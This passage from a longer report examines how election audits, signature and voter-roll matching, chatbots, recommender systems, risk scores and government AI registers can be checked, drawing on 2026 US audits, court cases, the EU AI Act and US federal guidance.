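Every risk-limiting audit assumes that the paper ballots correctly record the votes. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) lists what this requires: voters have read and approved their ballots, nobody has altered the ballots since, and officials know how many there are. If someone removed a box of ballots before the audit, even a perfect random sample of the rest could confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that the ballots are complete and unaltered, an audit "might be mere theater".

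Hand-marked ballots record what the voter marked, but a ballot printed by a touchscreen machine is a record of the voter's choice only if the voter reads it. According to the title of a 2021 study by Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, cited in *MERGE* (2024), voters mostly can verify such ballots but mostly don't. If a faulty machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the scanner and the auditors will both count the wrong vote.

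Rivest still classes these machines as software-independent, assuming that enough voters check the paper record. If a machine changed 1,000 votes and 5 per cent of the affected voters noticed, about 50 people would complain, which should be enough to raise the alarm. But officials couldn't tell from the paper records which other votes had been changed, and might assume that the 50 had pressed the wrong button.

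### What the November 2026 audits found

Vote scanners mostly use fixed rules to read a filled oval or a printed code, so the audits of the US midterm elections do not test AI. But officials could use the same procedure if a neural network read the ballots.

Georgia's touchscreens print a readable list of the voter's choices and a QR code. Scanners count the votes from the code, which voters can't read. In a risk-limiting audit, workers check the machine totals by hand against the readable text, according to Homan's *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026), which covered the audit of the May primaries. The November audit covered 20 contests and more than a million ballots, and matched the reported results for 99.98 per cent of vote opportunities, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*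 (2026).

The company Enhanced Voting also checked images of all 4.2 million ballots. It found discrepancies in 204, or about one in 20,000, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). Only 14 of these were in-person ballots printed by the touchscreen machines. An image audit can cover every ballot cheaply, but it relies on the images matching the paper ballots. Because the hand count doesn't rely on the images, the two checks together are stronger evidence than the image audit alone.

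Kansas had the closest races. KSAL's *November Election Certified Following Audits* reports that three statewide candidates won by 11,100, 6,900 and 5,600 votes among 1.119 million voters, and that audits changed fewer than 100 votes across the three contests. The state's elections director attributed the changes to people who circled names or marked their ballots in other odd ways. Ballot polling would need roughly 184,000 ballots to confirm the smallest lead at a 10 per cent risk limit, while a comparison audit that found no errors would need about 960.

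A new Wyoming law required counties to hand-count 5 per cent of ballots in certain races, and all 23 counties confirmed their machine counts. Campbell County found ten discrepancies and concluded that its hand-counters had made all of them, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Hand counts can therefore contain errors too, but people can resolve them by rechecking the ballots. The audits were also cheap. Albany and Washakie counties estimated that theirs cost about $500, and Crook County's cost about $70.

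Colorado's risk-limiting audit found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) describes an audit of the governor's race that compares whole batches of ballots with the machines' totals for those batches. Texas started its first statewide risk-limiting audit, of a Senate race the winner led by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). At a 5 per cent risk limit, ballot polling could confirm a lead that large by checking only about 400 ballots.

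### Which other tasks leave a record to check?

Ballot audits work because voters approve a record that doesn't depend on the counting software, people can agree on what that record shows, and officials can recount every ballot if the audited sample raises doubts. Other election tasks lack at least one of these advantages.

| Task | Record outside the system | Who can say what is correct | What officials can do about an error |
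|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | Paper ballots | Anyone who can read them | Count all the ballots by hand |
| Matching signatures | Signatures on the envelope and on file | For certain, only the person who signed | Let the voter confirm a rejected ballot before the deadline |
| Matching voters to citizenship data | Passports, birth certificates and naturalisation papers | An official who has seen the papers | Restore the voter, if there is time |
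| Answering voters' questions | Election law and official notices | An election official | Correct the chatbot, which may be too late for people who relied on it |
| Recommending posts and videos | Only the platform's own logs | Nobody, because no post has a correct audience | At most, hold the election again |

### Signatures on envelopes

In many US states, officials compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with signatures on file. Some counties let software accept the clearest matches and send the rest to staff. Reuters counted at least 29 such counties in eight states in 2020. In Clark County, Nevada, the software accepted about 30 per cent of signatures that year, and people examined the others.

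The envelope is a paper record, but it doesn't show who signed it, so if a human examiner disagrees with the software, either could be wrong. Kam and colleagues avoided this problem in *Signature Authentication by Forensic Document Examiners* (2001) by testing people on signatures whose true authors they knew. Untrained people rejected about 26 per cent of genuine signatures and accepted about 6 per cent of forgeries. Professional examiners rejected about 7 per cent of genuine signatures and accepted 0.5 per cent of forgeries. An election office could test its software in the same way by having volunteers sign their names on several occasions and having others imitate their signatures. The volunteers should include older people and people with illnesses that affect their handwriting.

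Genuine signatures far outnumber forgeries in a real election, so even a low error rate mostly harms legitimate voters. Suppose a county receives 200,000 postal ballots, 20 of them forged, and its signature check rejects 18 of the forgeries and 1 per cent of the genuine ballots. It will reject about 2,000 genuine ballots, which is more than 99 per cent of all the ballots it rejects.

Many states let voters whose signatures were rejected confirm them, which tells officials whether the signatures were genuine for those who reply. Nobody asks the voters whose ballots were accepted, so the office has the selective-labels problem in reverse, learning about its wrongful rejections but not its wrongful acceptances. To find wrongful acceptances, it could contact a random sample of people whose ballots it accepted and ask whether they had voted by post. However, it can't undo a wrongful acceptance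 once staff have separated the ballot from its envelope to keep the vote secret.

Officials can compare ballot rejection rates across groups without knowing which rejections were correct. Washington's state auditor found that counties had rejected Black voters' ballots in the 2020 general election at four times the rate of white voters' ballots. The auditor found no evidence of bias in the reviewers' decisions, so the gap alone didn't establish the cause. A county that adds software to ballot review should record the software's output separately from the staff's decisions. Otherwise it won't know whether the software widened the gap.

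### Names on the voter roll

States also match their voter rolls against other databases to find people who have moved, died or registered without being citizens, but this can produce many false alarms. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel et al., 2020) studied a programme that compared names and dates of birth to find people registered in two states. The paper estimated that one of the programme's proposed strategies for removing voters would impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

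Wisconsin happened to produce better evidence, because people flagged as having moved could still vote at their old address. *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber et al., 2021) found that at least 4 per cent of them had been flagged wrongly and voted there, and that this was twice as likely for flagged minority voters as for flagged white voters. The true error rate must have been higher, since some people who hadn't moved didn't vote.

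The main dispute in 2026 concerned SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a federal system originally used to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. The Trump administration expanded it in 2025 so that states could use it to check voters' citizenship, as Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) describes. Public accounts describe SAVE as a search across government databases but don't establish whether the matching uses machine learning, so its errors are evidence about automated matching in general rather than about AI. Critics attribute the errors largely to incomplete or outdated records. For example, an old file may still list someone who became a citizen in 2015 as a foreigner.

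Even a system that rarely makes errors will wrongly flag many people when it checks millions of voters. Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that Texas checked the names of its 18 million registered voters. If a system wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000, it would flag about 1,800 citizens on a list that size.

Even when a system wrongly flags only a small share of voters, a large share of its flags can be wrong. In Maricopa County, Arizona, 52 of the first 60 voters flagged as possible noncitizens were citizens, according to Votebeat reporting cited in Latina Lista's *Who Decides Whether Our Name Stays on the Voter Rolls?* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Noncitizen Voter Lists* (2026) reports that a review in the county reduced 207 possible cases to eight, and that Nevada found no noncitizen voters among 1,500 people it initially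 suspected. These figures come from particular lists and can't be combined into an error rate for SAVE.

Shortly before the November election, the Justice Department asked California to set aside ballots from 20,930 people it suspected of being noncitizens. Researchers at UCLA couldn't find 8,880 of them, or 42 per cent, in the state's current voter file, and at least 22 appeared to be citizens, according to Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026). Immigrant-rights groups submitted this analysis in a lawsuit against the administration.

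The 42 per cent is not the share of people wrongly identified as noncitizens, because some may have cancelled their registration and the researchers' own matching may have missed others. The 22 is only a minimum. Nobody had published a reliable estimate of how many people on the list were noncitizens, which a court would want to know before holding back their ballots. A federal district judge and then an appeals court refused the request.

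States that checked voters individually caused different problems. In Utah, more than 4,000 flagged voters who hadn't answered a letter received ballots for federal races only, according to Human Rights Watch. Like the US tax agency's postal audits, this treats a failure to reply as evidence against the person. Alaska sent letters to more than 3,000 voters and marked them inactive, then restored hundreds of them.

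SAVE probably had a limited effect on the November result. A judge had blocked the programme in June, and the Supreme Court allowed it again on 25 September. National Memo's *False Alarm! Trump's DHS Minions Find Nearly Zero Noncitizen Illegal Voters* (2026) explains that by then most states could no longer remove voters in bulk, because federal law forbids this in the 90 days before a federal election. Mass removals could resume after the election. The ballot audits couldn't measure the harm to wrongly flagged citizens, because those who stayed at home cast no ballot that could be sampled.

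An election office can check the flags before it acts on them. It could choose 200 at random, look for proof of citizenship in records it already holds, and send no letters if too many of the 200 turn out to be citizens. Finding the noncitizens the system missed is much harder because they are rare. If Texas examined 3,000 random unflagged voters and found no noncitizens, noncitizens could still make up as much as 0.1 per cent of unflagged voters, or about 18,000 people.

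Software independence partly applies to the voter roll. Rivest gives the example of an electronic poll book, which officials use to mark who has voted. If it creates no paper record as each person votes, officials have to trust its software to know how many ballots there should be. For the roll, an election office can keep a similar record by saving a dated copy before any matching and the reason for each removal. Nobody could then remove voters without leaving a trace, though the copy wouldn't show which removals were right.

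### Chatbots that answer voters

An election official can easily judge a chatbot's answer about the voter registration deadline because the law sets the date. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, had officials and other experts rate five leading models' answers to 26 questions voters might ask. They judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Developers have since replaced these models, so the result is a poor guide to current accuracy, but the method is still useful and an election office could repeat it every month.

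Choosing the test questions is harder than grading the answers. Most people ask about opening hours and polling places, but the most serious mistakes may affect someone with a criminal conviction or someone who moved a week ago. A random sample of 300 conversations could include nobody in either situation. The election office should therefore test such cases separately, in every language it offers, and more often as deadlines approach.

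An election office that runs its own chatbot can save the conversations, restrict the answers to official text and link to the relevant notice. It can send test questions to a commercial chatbot, but it can't see what voters asked or what answers they received. There is little public data on how many election offices run chatbots. The November 2026 ballot audits didn't cover chatbots, so we can't use them to determine how many voters received a wrong date or address.

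Chatbots' political advice is harder to judge than their answers about voting procedure. Before the 2025 Dutch election, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots voter profiles designed to match particular parties. More than half the time, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the profile. The authority could detect this bias because it knew which party each profile should match. For a real voter with mixed opinions, there may be no correct recommendation.

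The election category in the EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters don't directly encounter, such as campaign-organising software. A chatbot built to persuade voters fits this category, but signature-matching software doesn't obviously fit, even though it can determine whether someone's vote counts.

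### Feeds that election authorities don't run

Rivest's definition excludes software's influence on how voters choose. A touchscreen that showed one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others might win that candidate votes, but there is no correct outcome to compare the result with until voters have chosen. Recommender systems, which select the posts and videos each platform user sees, raise this problem for whole electorates. Election authorities don't buy or operate these systems, yet a court may have to decide whether one has spoiled an election.

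In 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court had to decide whether to let a presidential election result stand. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled poorly until shortly before the vote, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 per cent. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president released declassified intelligence documents, and on 6 December the court annulled the election.

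The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. According to the documents, one user had also paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The court cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. The intelligence services gave the public summaries, but not the account data needed to repeat the analysis.

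A recount could establish how people had voted, but not why. To connect the accounts to the result, someone would have to show that the accounts were coordinated, that this coordination led TikTok's recommender to show their videos to more people, that these people were Romanian voters, and that some of them changed their vote. The documents mostly concerned coordination and payment. Undeclared campaign funding can be illegal even if it doesn't affect the result, but a court deciding whether the violation changed who won would need to know how large the effect was.

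Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so many people would have had to vote differently to keep him out of the run-off. Only about 2,700 votes separated second and third place, so a much smaller effect could have changed his opponent. The available evidence gave no reliable estimate of the effect in either case.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 with an urgent report on when courts may cancel elections. The commission said a court should do so only in exceptional circumstances and should explain precisely which violations occurred and how they could have affected the result. Classified intelligence could provide context but shouldn't be the sole basis for a decision, because the public can't verify it. The commission acknowledged that violations in online campaigns are hard to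 prove. It didn't rule on the facts of the Romanian case.

This is close to the German court's position. A voter doesn't have to understand TikTok's recommender, but someone outside the government should be able to examine the evidence for cancelling a vote. Under this standard, a court that can't get such evidence in time may have to let a manipulated election stand.

### Getting data from the platforms

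Platforms can measure some effects of their recommenders by experiment. For three months around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. The change substantially altered what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had changed its algorithm during the study to reduce unreliable news, so the comparison may not apply to the algorithm Meta used at other times. The experiment also measured the effect of a whole ranking method, whereas Romania's court needed to know the effect of one campaign.

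Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Researchers who study risks to elections can request access to publicly available data, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, such as records of what the recommender system showed to whom, they must apply through a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and plans for protecting the data. The procedure for requesting internal data opened only in October 2025.

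Researchers have had trouble getting public data from several platforms. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. Earlier that year a Berlin court had ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International data about the upcoming German election, but the court lifted the order in May, after the vote.

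The law is better suited to studying an election afterwards than to settling a dispute over one. Romania's court annulled the vote 12 days after polling day, but an application for internal data can take months. Article 40 also gives access to researchers and regulators, so an election court would still need some way to obtain their findings. The Commission did act quickly on 5 December 2024, the day before the annulment, when it ordered TikTok to preserve data relevant to election risks, including data on its recommender system.

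Preserved logs can show which accounts acted together and how many people saw their videos, but not how those people would have voted without the videos. To estimate that, a platform would have to exclude suspected coordinated accounts from the feeds of a small random group of users during the campaign, and let independent researchers survey both that group and users with the normal feed. Electoral authorities would have to agree on this with the platform before the campaign begins, and someone other than the platform would have to decide which accounts to exclude.

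## What can legislatures, courts and public auditors demand to see?

Even when an agency can assess its AI system, outsiders may be unable to assess the agency. Suppose the benefits agency's director has learned from sampling that the score catches about 61 per cent of fraud and stops payments to 3,800 honest claimants a year. The legislature that funds the agency knows neither figure unless the director reports them or somebody has the power to demand them. The Australian departments behind Robodebt had legal advice and tribunal rulings against their method, but few people outside government knew.

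Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) summarises it as three conditions: the forum can observe what the actor does (information), require the actor to justify it (debate), and impose consequences (judgement). For the benefits agency, information would include the sample's results and the files behind them. Debate might be a hearing at which a committee asks why honest people go without money during investigations. Judgement could be a smaller budget or an order to switch the score off.

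Rost thinks all three conditions hold for AI in American medical devices. Manufacturers submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration before they sell a device, advisory committees question it in public, and the agency can order a recall. Rost made these ratings alone and accepts that another analyst might disagree on borderline cases. Most AI systems in government have no equivalent regulator, so outsiders have to rely on auditors, courts and legislatures.

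### Auditors who examine the system themselves

Public audit offices can usually inspect an agency's records without waiting for a lawsuit or a scandal, but they still need a standard to apply. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) found that complex automated systems needed better scrutiny than ministers were giving them, and set out a framework for auditing them. The framework covers who is responsible for an algorithm, the model and its data, privacy, and basic IT controls such as who can log in. Ethical questions are part of all four areas.

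The auditors then applied the framework to nine algorithms. Three met all the basic requirements, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). One of the three helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. The other six included a police system for forecasting where crime would occur, and nobody checked it for bias. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

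The National Office for Identity Data was the clearest example of an institution that could not assess its own system. It used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs but could not independently verify the results. The office had outsourced the algorithm's development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. If a member of parliament had asked whether the system rejected some groups' photographs more often, the office would have had no good answer.

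The auditors chose the nine algorithms through a risk analysis, so the three that met the requirements can't be used to estimate the share that would across the Dutch government. Meeting the requirements shows that an organisation has its algorithm under control, but doesn't necessarily show that the algorithm makes few mistakes.

The audit's effect depended on ministers, because the auditors could publish their criticism and ask the responsible minister to act, but couldn't order anyone to change a system. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the faults and to report to parliament. The auditors called the response of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because it seemed to conflict with her intentions. They also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess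 applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The US tax inspector general examined five AI systems that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). IRS staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use. They may well have been right, but an auditor can't confirm that without records. All five systems drew on a data warehouse whose web page advises users not to rely on it instead of the source systems for operational decisions. The IRS agreed to finish the impact assessments by November 2026.

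In 2023, the UK's National Audit Office found that the Department for Work and Pensions, which uses machine learning to look for benefit fraud, had only a limited ability to test whether its models treated protected groups unfairly. One reason was that claimants don't always answer the optional questions about themselves. Auditors can report that such data is missing, but they can't get it from an agency's files.

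### Two secret scores in court

Courts usually see a system through one person's case. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges that followed a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the company kept the formula secret.

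In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It reasoned that the defendant could check the answers on which his scores were based, and that the judge had other information. But it barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required written warnings with every report. These included warnings that the formula was secret and that nobody had completed a study validating the tool on Wisconsin's population.

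The second warning is more troubling because the court knew there was no local evidence and told judges so instead of requiring the state to collect some. A judge who reads the warning learns that the score might be wrong, but not how often or for whom.

People could measure the formula's results even though the formula was secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with the later arrests of more than 7,000 people in a Florida county. Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk. As Rost notes, other researchers found that the tool predicted reoffending little better than untrained volunteers did. Arrests are an imperfect record of crime, but the Wisconsin court could have asked for the same comparison that ProPublica made.

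Teachers in Houston got further. Their school district rated them partly by a score that the software company SAS Institute calculated from pupils' test results, and a teacher could lose their job over a low score. The district admitted that it didn't check the scores or pay anyone else to check them, and that teachers could not recalculate their own. Correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, because the calculation linked them.

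In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due-process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. The district had argued that the teachers could not force the company to reveal its trade secrets. The judge replied that if a secret algorithm made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the policy while keeping the trade secrets protected. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on unverifiable scores.

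Loomis couldn't recalculate his score either, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why the two rulings differ. They differ partly because a sentencing judge was supposed to weigh COMPAS against other evidence, while Houston treated a low score as a ground for dismissal. The benefits agency's use of its score is closer to Houston's, because payments stop before an investigator has opened the file. Neither ruling settles the matter for other courts, because *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's and the Houston case never reached trial.

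The Houston ruling also offers limited protection, because it concerned whether the company had calculated the scores correctly, not whether they measured good teaching. The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too poor a measure to use, because the constitution lets governments use fairly imprecise methods. An agency could therefore satisfy the ruling with a score that is wrong most of the time, as long as every claimant can recalculate it.

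### What a register tells a legislature

A legislature can't question an agency about an AI system it doesn't know exists. The UK and the US therefore publish lists of AI systems their agencies use, though the two countries count different things.

| | UK algorithmic transparency records | US federal AI inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Latest count | 125 in April 2026, up from 59 in May 2025 | 3,611 for 2025, up from 2,133 for 2024 |
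| What it covers | Tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public | AI uses at about 40 agencies, including planned and retired ones |
| Who must report | Departments, and related public bodies that serve or deal with the public | Federal agencies outside defence and intelligence |
| Main gaps | Local councils and other bodies for which records are only recommended | Defence, intelligence, other non-public uses and most basic research |

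The UK government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, records of every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*. The promise excluded the public bodies attached to departments. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets organisations withhold details that could harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people game the system. When asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, a minister pointed to these records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The Dutch register had a larger gap, containing only 5 per cent of the government's 433 known AI systems in 2024, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to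 risk* (2024).

Growth in the American list is a poor measure of growth in use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some entries are too vague to be useful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output was listed as "text".

Auditors sometimes find AI systems that agencies have left out of their inventories. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* reports that the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for the project. The inspector general thought the project belonged in the government's high-impact category, which carries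 extra duties. SBA managers disagreed, although the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent.

Even a complete register would show a legislature only what to ask about. An entry would be much more useful if it gave the date of the last test against real outcomes, the number of cases, the error rates and who carried out the test. An empty field would also be useful, because it would show the legislature what information was missing.

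Legislatures, courts and auditors also depend on records that agencies may not have to keep. In August 2026 the US National Archives issued guidance that using AI doesn't automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Retention rules don't apply to AI that officials use for "personal convenience", according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). This could matter in a benefits appeal. If a caseworker reads a chatbot's summary instead of the file and nobody keeps the summary, the judge can't find out what it omitted.

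### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders some of the strongest powers, but most of the relevant duties have not started. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include decisions on essential public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply.

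Once the duties apply, a public body that uses a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The body must suspend the system if it has reason to think its use puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Before first using the system, it must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights, report the result to a regulator and register its use in an EU database. Police and migration authorities register in a section the public can't see.

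National inspectors, called market surveillance authorities, can demand a supplier's documentation and its training and test data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents and, if these aren't enough, ask for a test of the system. Each country decides to what extent to fine its own public bodies. Audit offices gain no special powers and rely on national law.

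The supplier still produces most of the evidence about accuracy. For most of the listed uses, it certifies its own system without an outside examiner. The agency must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions, but the act doesn't require it to review a random sample of unflagged claims.

The American rules make the agency responsible for more of the testing. OMB's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these uses or stop using the AI for them. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment with an independent review, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. An agency that can't see a supplier's model may test it by sending queries, or may give the supplier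 test data and have the supplier run the test and report the results.

The table compares what the two sets of rules do for each condition of assessment.

| Condition | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US memo M-25-21, high-impact uses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome evidence | Mostly left to the supplier, which tests accuracy before and after sale | The agency must test and monitor, but may let the supplier run the test |
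| Access | The supplier's instructions, and logs under the agency's control | Left to the contract with the supplier |
| Capacity | Trained people to oversee the system | Training for the people who use it |
| Independence | Inspectors outside the agency | A reviewer within the agency |
| Authority | The agency must suspend a risky system, and inspectors can force its withdrawal | The agency must stop a use that doesn't comply, unless its own AI chief grants a waiver |

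Compliance with the American deadline was uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses, filled in the required fields for all 90 that it had deployed. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor published an update.

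Formal waivers were rare, possibly because agencies could remove the duties more easily by reclassifying a system as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two office assistants. Some of these changes may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails plays little part in decisions about anyone's rights. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, often because the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision.

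This test works poorly for the benefits agency because its managers could say that an investigator makes the final decision, even though claimants lose their payments as soon as the system flags them. The high-impact category may also be shrinking in practice. An August 2026 memo from the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

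Suppliers keep some protection as well. OMB told agencies to collect information about whether language models were politically unbiased, but warned them against demanding sensitive technical details (Collins 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

### Could AI help the overseers?

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could make government easier to oversee. Judges and legislators who can't follow an expert agency's reasoning check its procedure instead, and agencies respond by writing longer documents. The latest US revision of the limit on fine-particle pollution took three years to change one number and produced a 200-page preamble. Caputo wants a "scrutable" state, in which outsiders can understand what an agency decided, why, and who was responsible.

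Congressional staff could question an AI system loaded with the full record of a new rule. They might ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how the estimate would change under different assumptions. GAO and other bodies that work for Congress could run the system. A person refused a benefit could get an explanation of what evidence was missing instead of a form letter.

Caputo also proposes three legal rules for the AI that agencies use:

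- **A dossier** for each consequential system would become part of the record that courts review. It would cover the system's purpose, data, tested performance, monitoring, changes and contract terms, including anything the supplier refuses to disclose.
- **A trigger for material changes** would require an agency to give notice and explain the expected effects when an update significantly alters outcomes, reasoning or the groups affected.
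- **Deference to audit** would mean that courts presume the technical side of a decision to be reasonable if the agency has met a defined audit standard. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw.

The first two rules would have helped in the court cases. A dossier on COMPAS would have had to report how well the tool performed in Wisconsin, or state that this was unknown. Caputo would also let a challenger's experts examine trade secrets under a confidentiality order, so that secrecy alone couldn't end a case.

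Deferring to audits is riskier, because an agency can pass some audits without anyone counting its errors. Courts would then be deferring to paperwork, which Caputo wants them to stop doing. The presumption would be safer if it required someone who had no part in buying the system to test it against outcomes in the agency's own cases. Caputo acknowledges that auditors inside an agency may lack independence, and proposes adding outside auditors and a central review of the most important systems.

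He also says he would be wrong if the cost of oversight grew at least as fast as the complexity of what it covers, because the dossier would then become one more layer of procedure. The benefits agency's case partly tests this. Its random sample costs nearly the same however many claims it receives. When the supplier updates the model, the agency can run the new version on the same files, because the investigators' findings don't depend on the score. So one audit can cover many decisions and several versions, until the claims change. But the findings can't be used to assess the summarising tool or the chatbot. An agency with 40 different systems may need 40 sets of evidence, and it can't yet assume that AI will supply the correct answers cheaply.

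The tools for legislators can only analyse what is in the record. In early 2014, Michigan's records would have shown a fast-growing penalty fund and no re-examinations of fraud findings. A good assistant might have pointed out that nobody had measured the error rate, which would have been very useful if a committee had then demanded a sample.

Legislators would also have to judge the assistant. Their staff could test it on 50 old records in which experts have found a serious weakness. Half the staff would use the assistant and half would work without it, and they would count how many weaknesses each group finds. An agency shouldn't supply the assistant that examines its work because, as Caputo warns, the agency could design one that plays down the costs of its proposals. He also concedes that AI can't make legislators oversee an agency they would rather leave alone and blame later.

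## Who decides how much error is acceptable, and what do citizens accept?

A legislature that obtains the benefits agency's error rates still has to decide whether they are acceptable. Sandri and Novelli's measurement framework leaves this value judgement open. They warn that the problem becomes acute when institutions leave such judgements to private suppliers without saying so.

Suppose the director can set the fraud score to flag either 2,000 or 5,000 of the year's 100,000 claims.

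| | Flag 2,000 | Flag 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 1,200 |
| Frauds missed | 1,200 | 800 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 1,200 | 3,800 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 40% | 24% |
| Share of fraud caught | 40% | 60% |
| Claims classified correctly | 97.6% | 95.4% |

Overall accuracy favours flagging 2,000 claims, but only because it counts a missed fraud and a wrongly flagged claimant as equally bad.

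Flagging 5,000 claims instead of 2,000 means investigators have to open 3,000 more files. It catches 400 more frauds and stops payments to 2,600 more honest people, or 6.5 for each extra fraud. The agency can use a random sample to estimate this ratio, but not to decide whether catching the extra fraud is worth the harm. If an average fraud costs the agency $5,200, the extra flags are worth it only if a month without money does less than $800 of harm to an honest claimant. The harm may be much smaller for a claimant with savings, and much larger for one who falls behind on the rent and loses her home.

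Every threshold implies an answer to this question. An agency that wants to do more good than harm should flag a claim when

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *h* ÷ *b*

where *p* is the probability that the claim is fraudulent, *h* is the harm of flagging an honest claimant, and *b* is the benefit of catching a fraud. If *h* is $800 and *b* is $5,200, the agency should flag claims with a fraud probability above about 13 per cent. The agency can also change *h*. If it kept paying people while it investigated them, a committee that would now reject 5,000 flags might accept them.

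### Value judgements in technical settings

If the supplier sets the score's default threshold at 80 and nobody at the agency changes it, the supplier has in effect chosen *h* ÷ *b*. It may have picked 80 because a long list of suspicious claims looks good in a sales demonstration.

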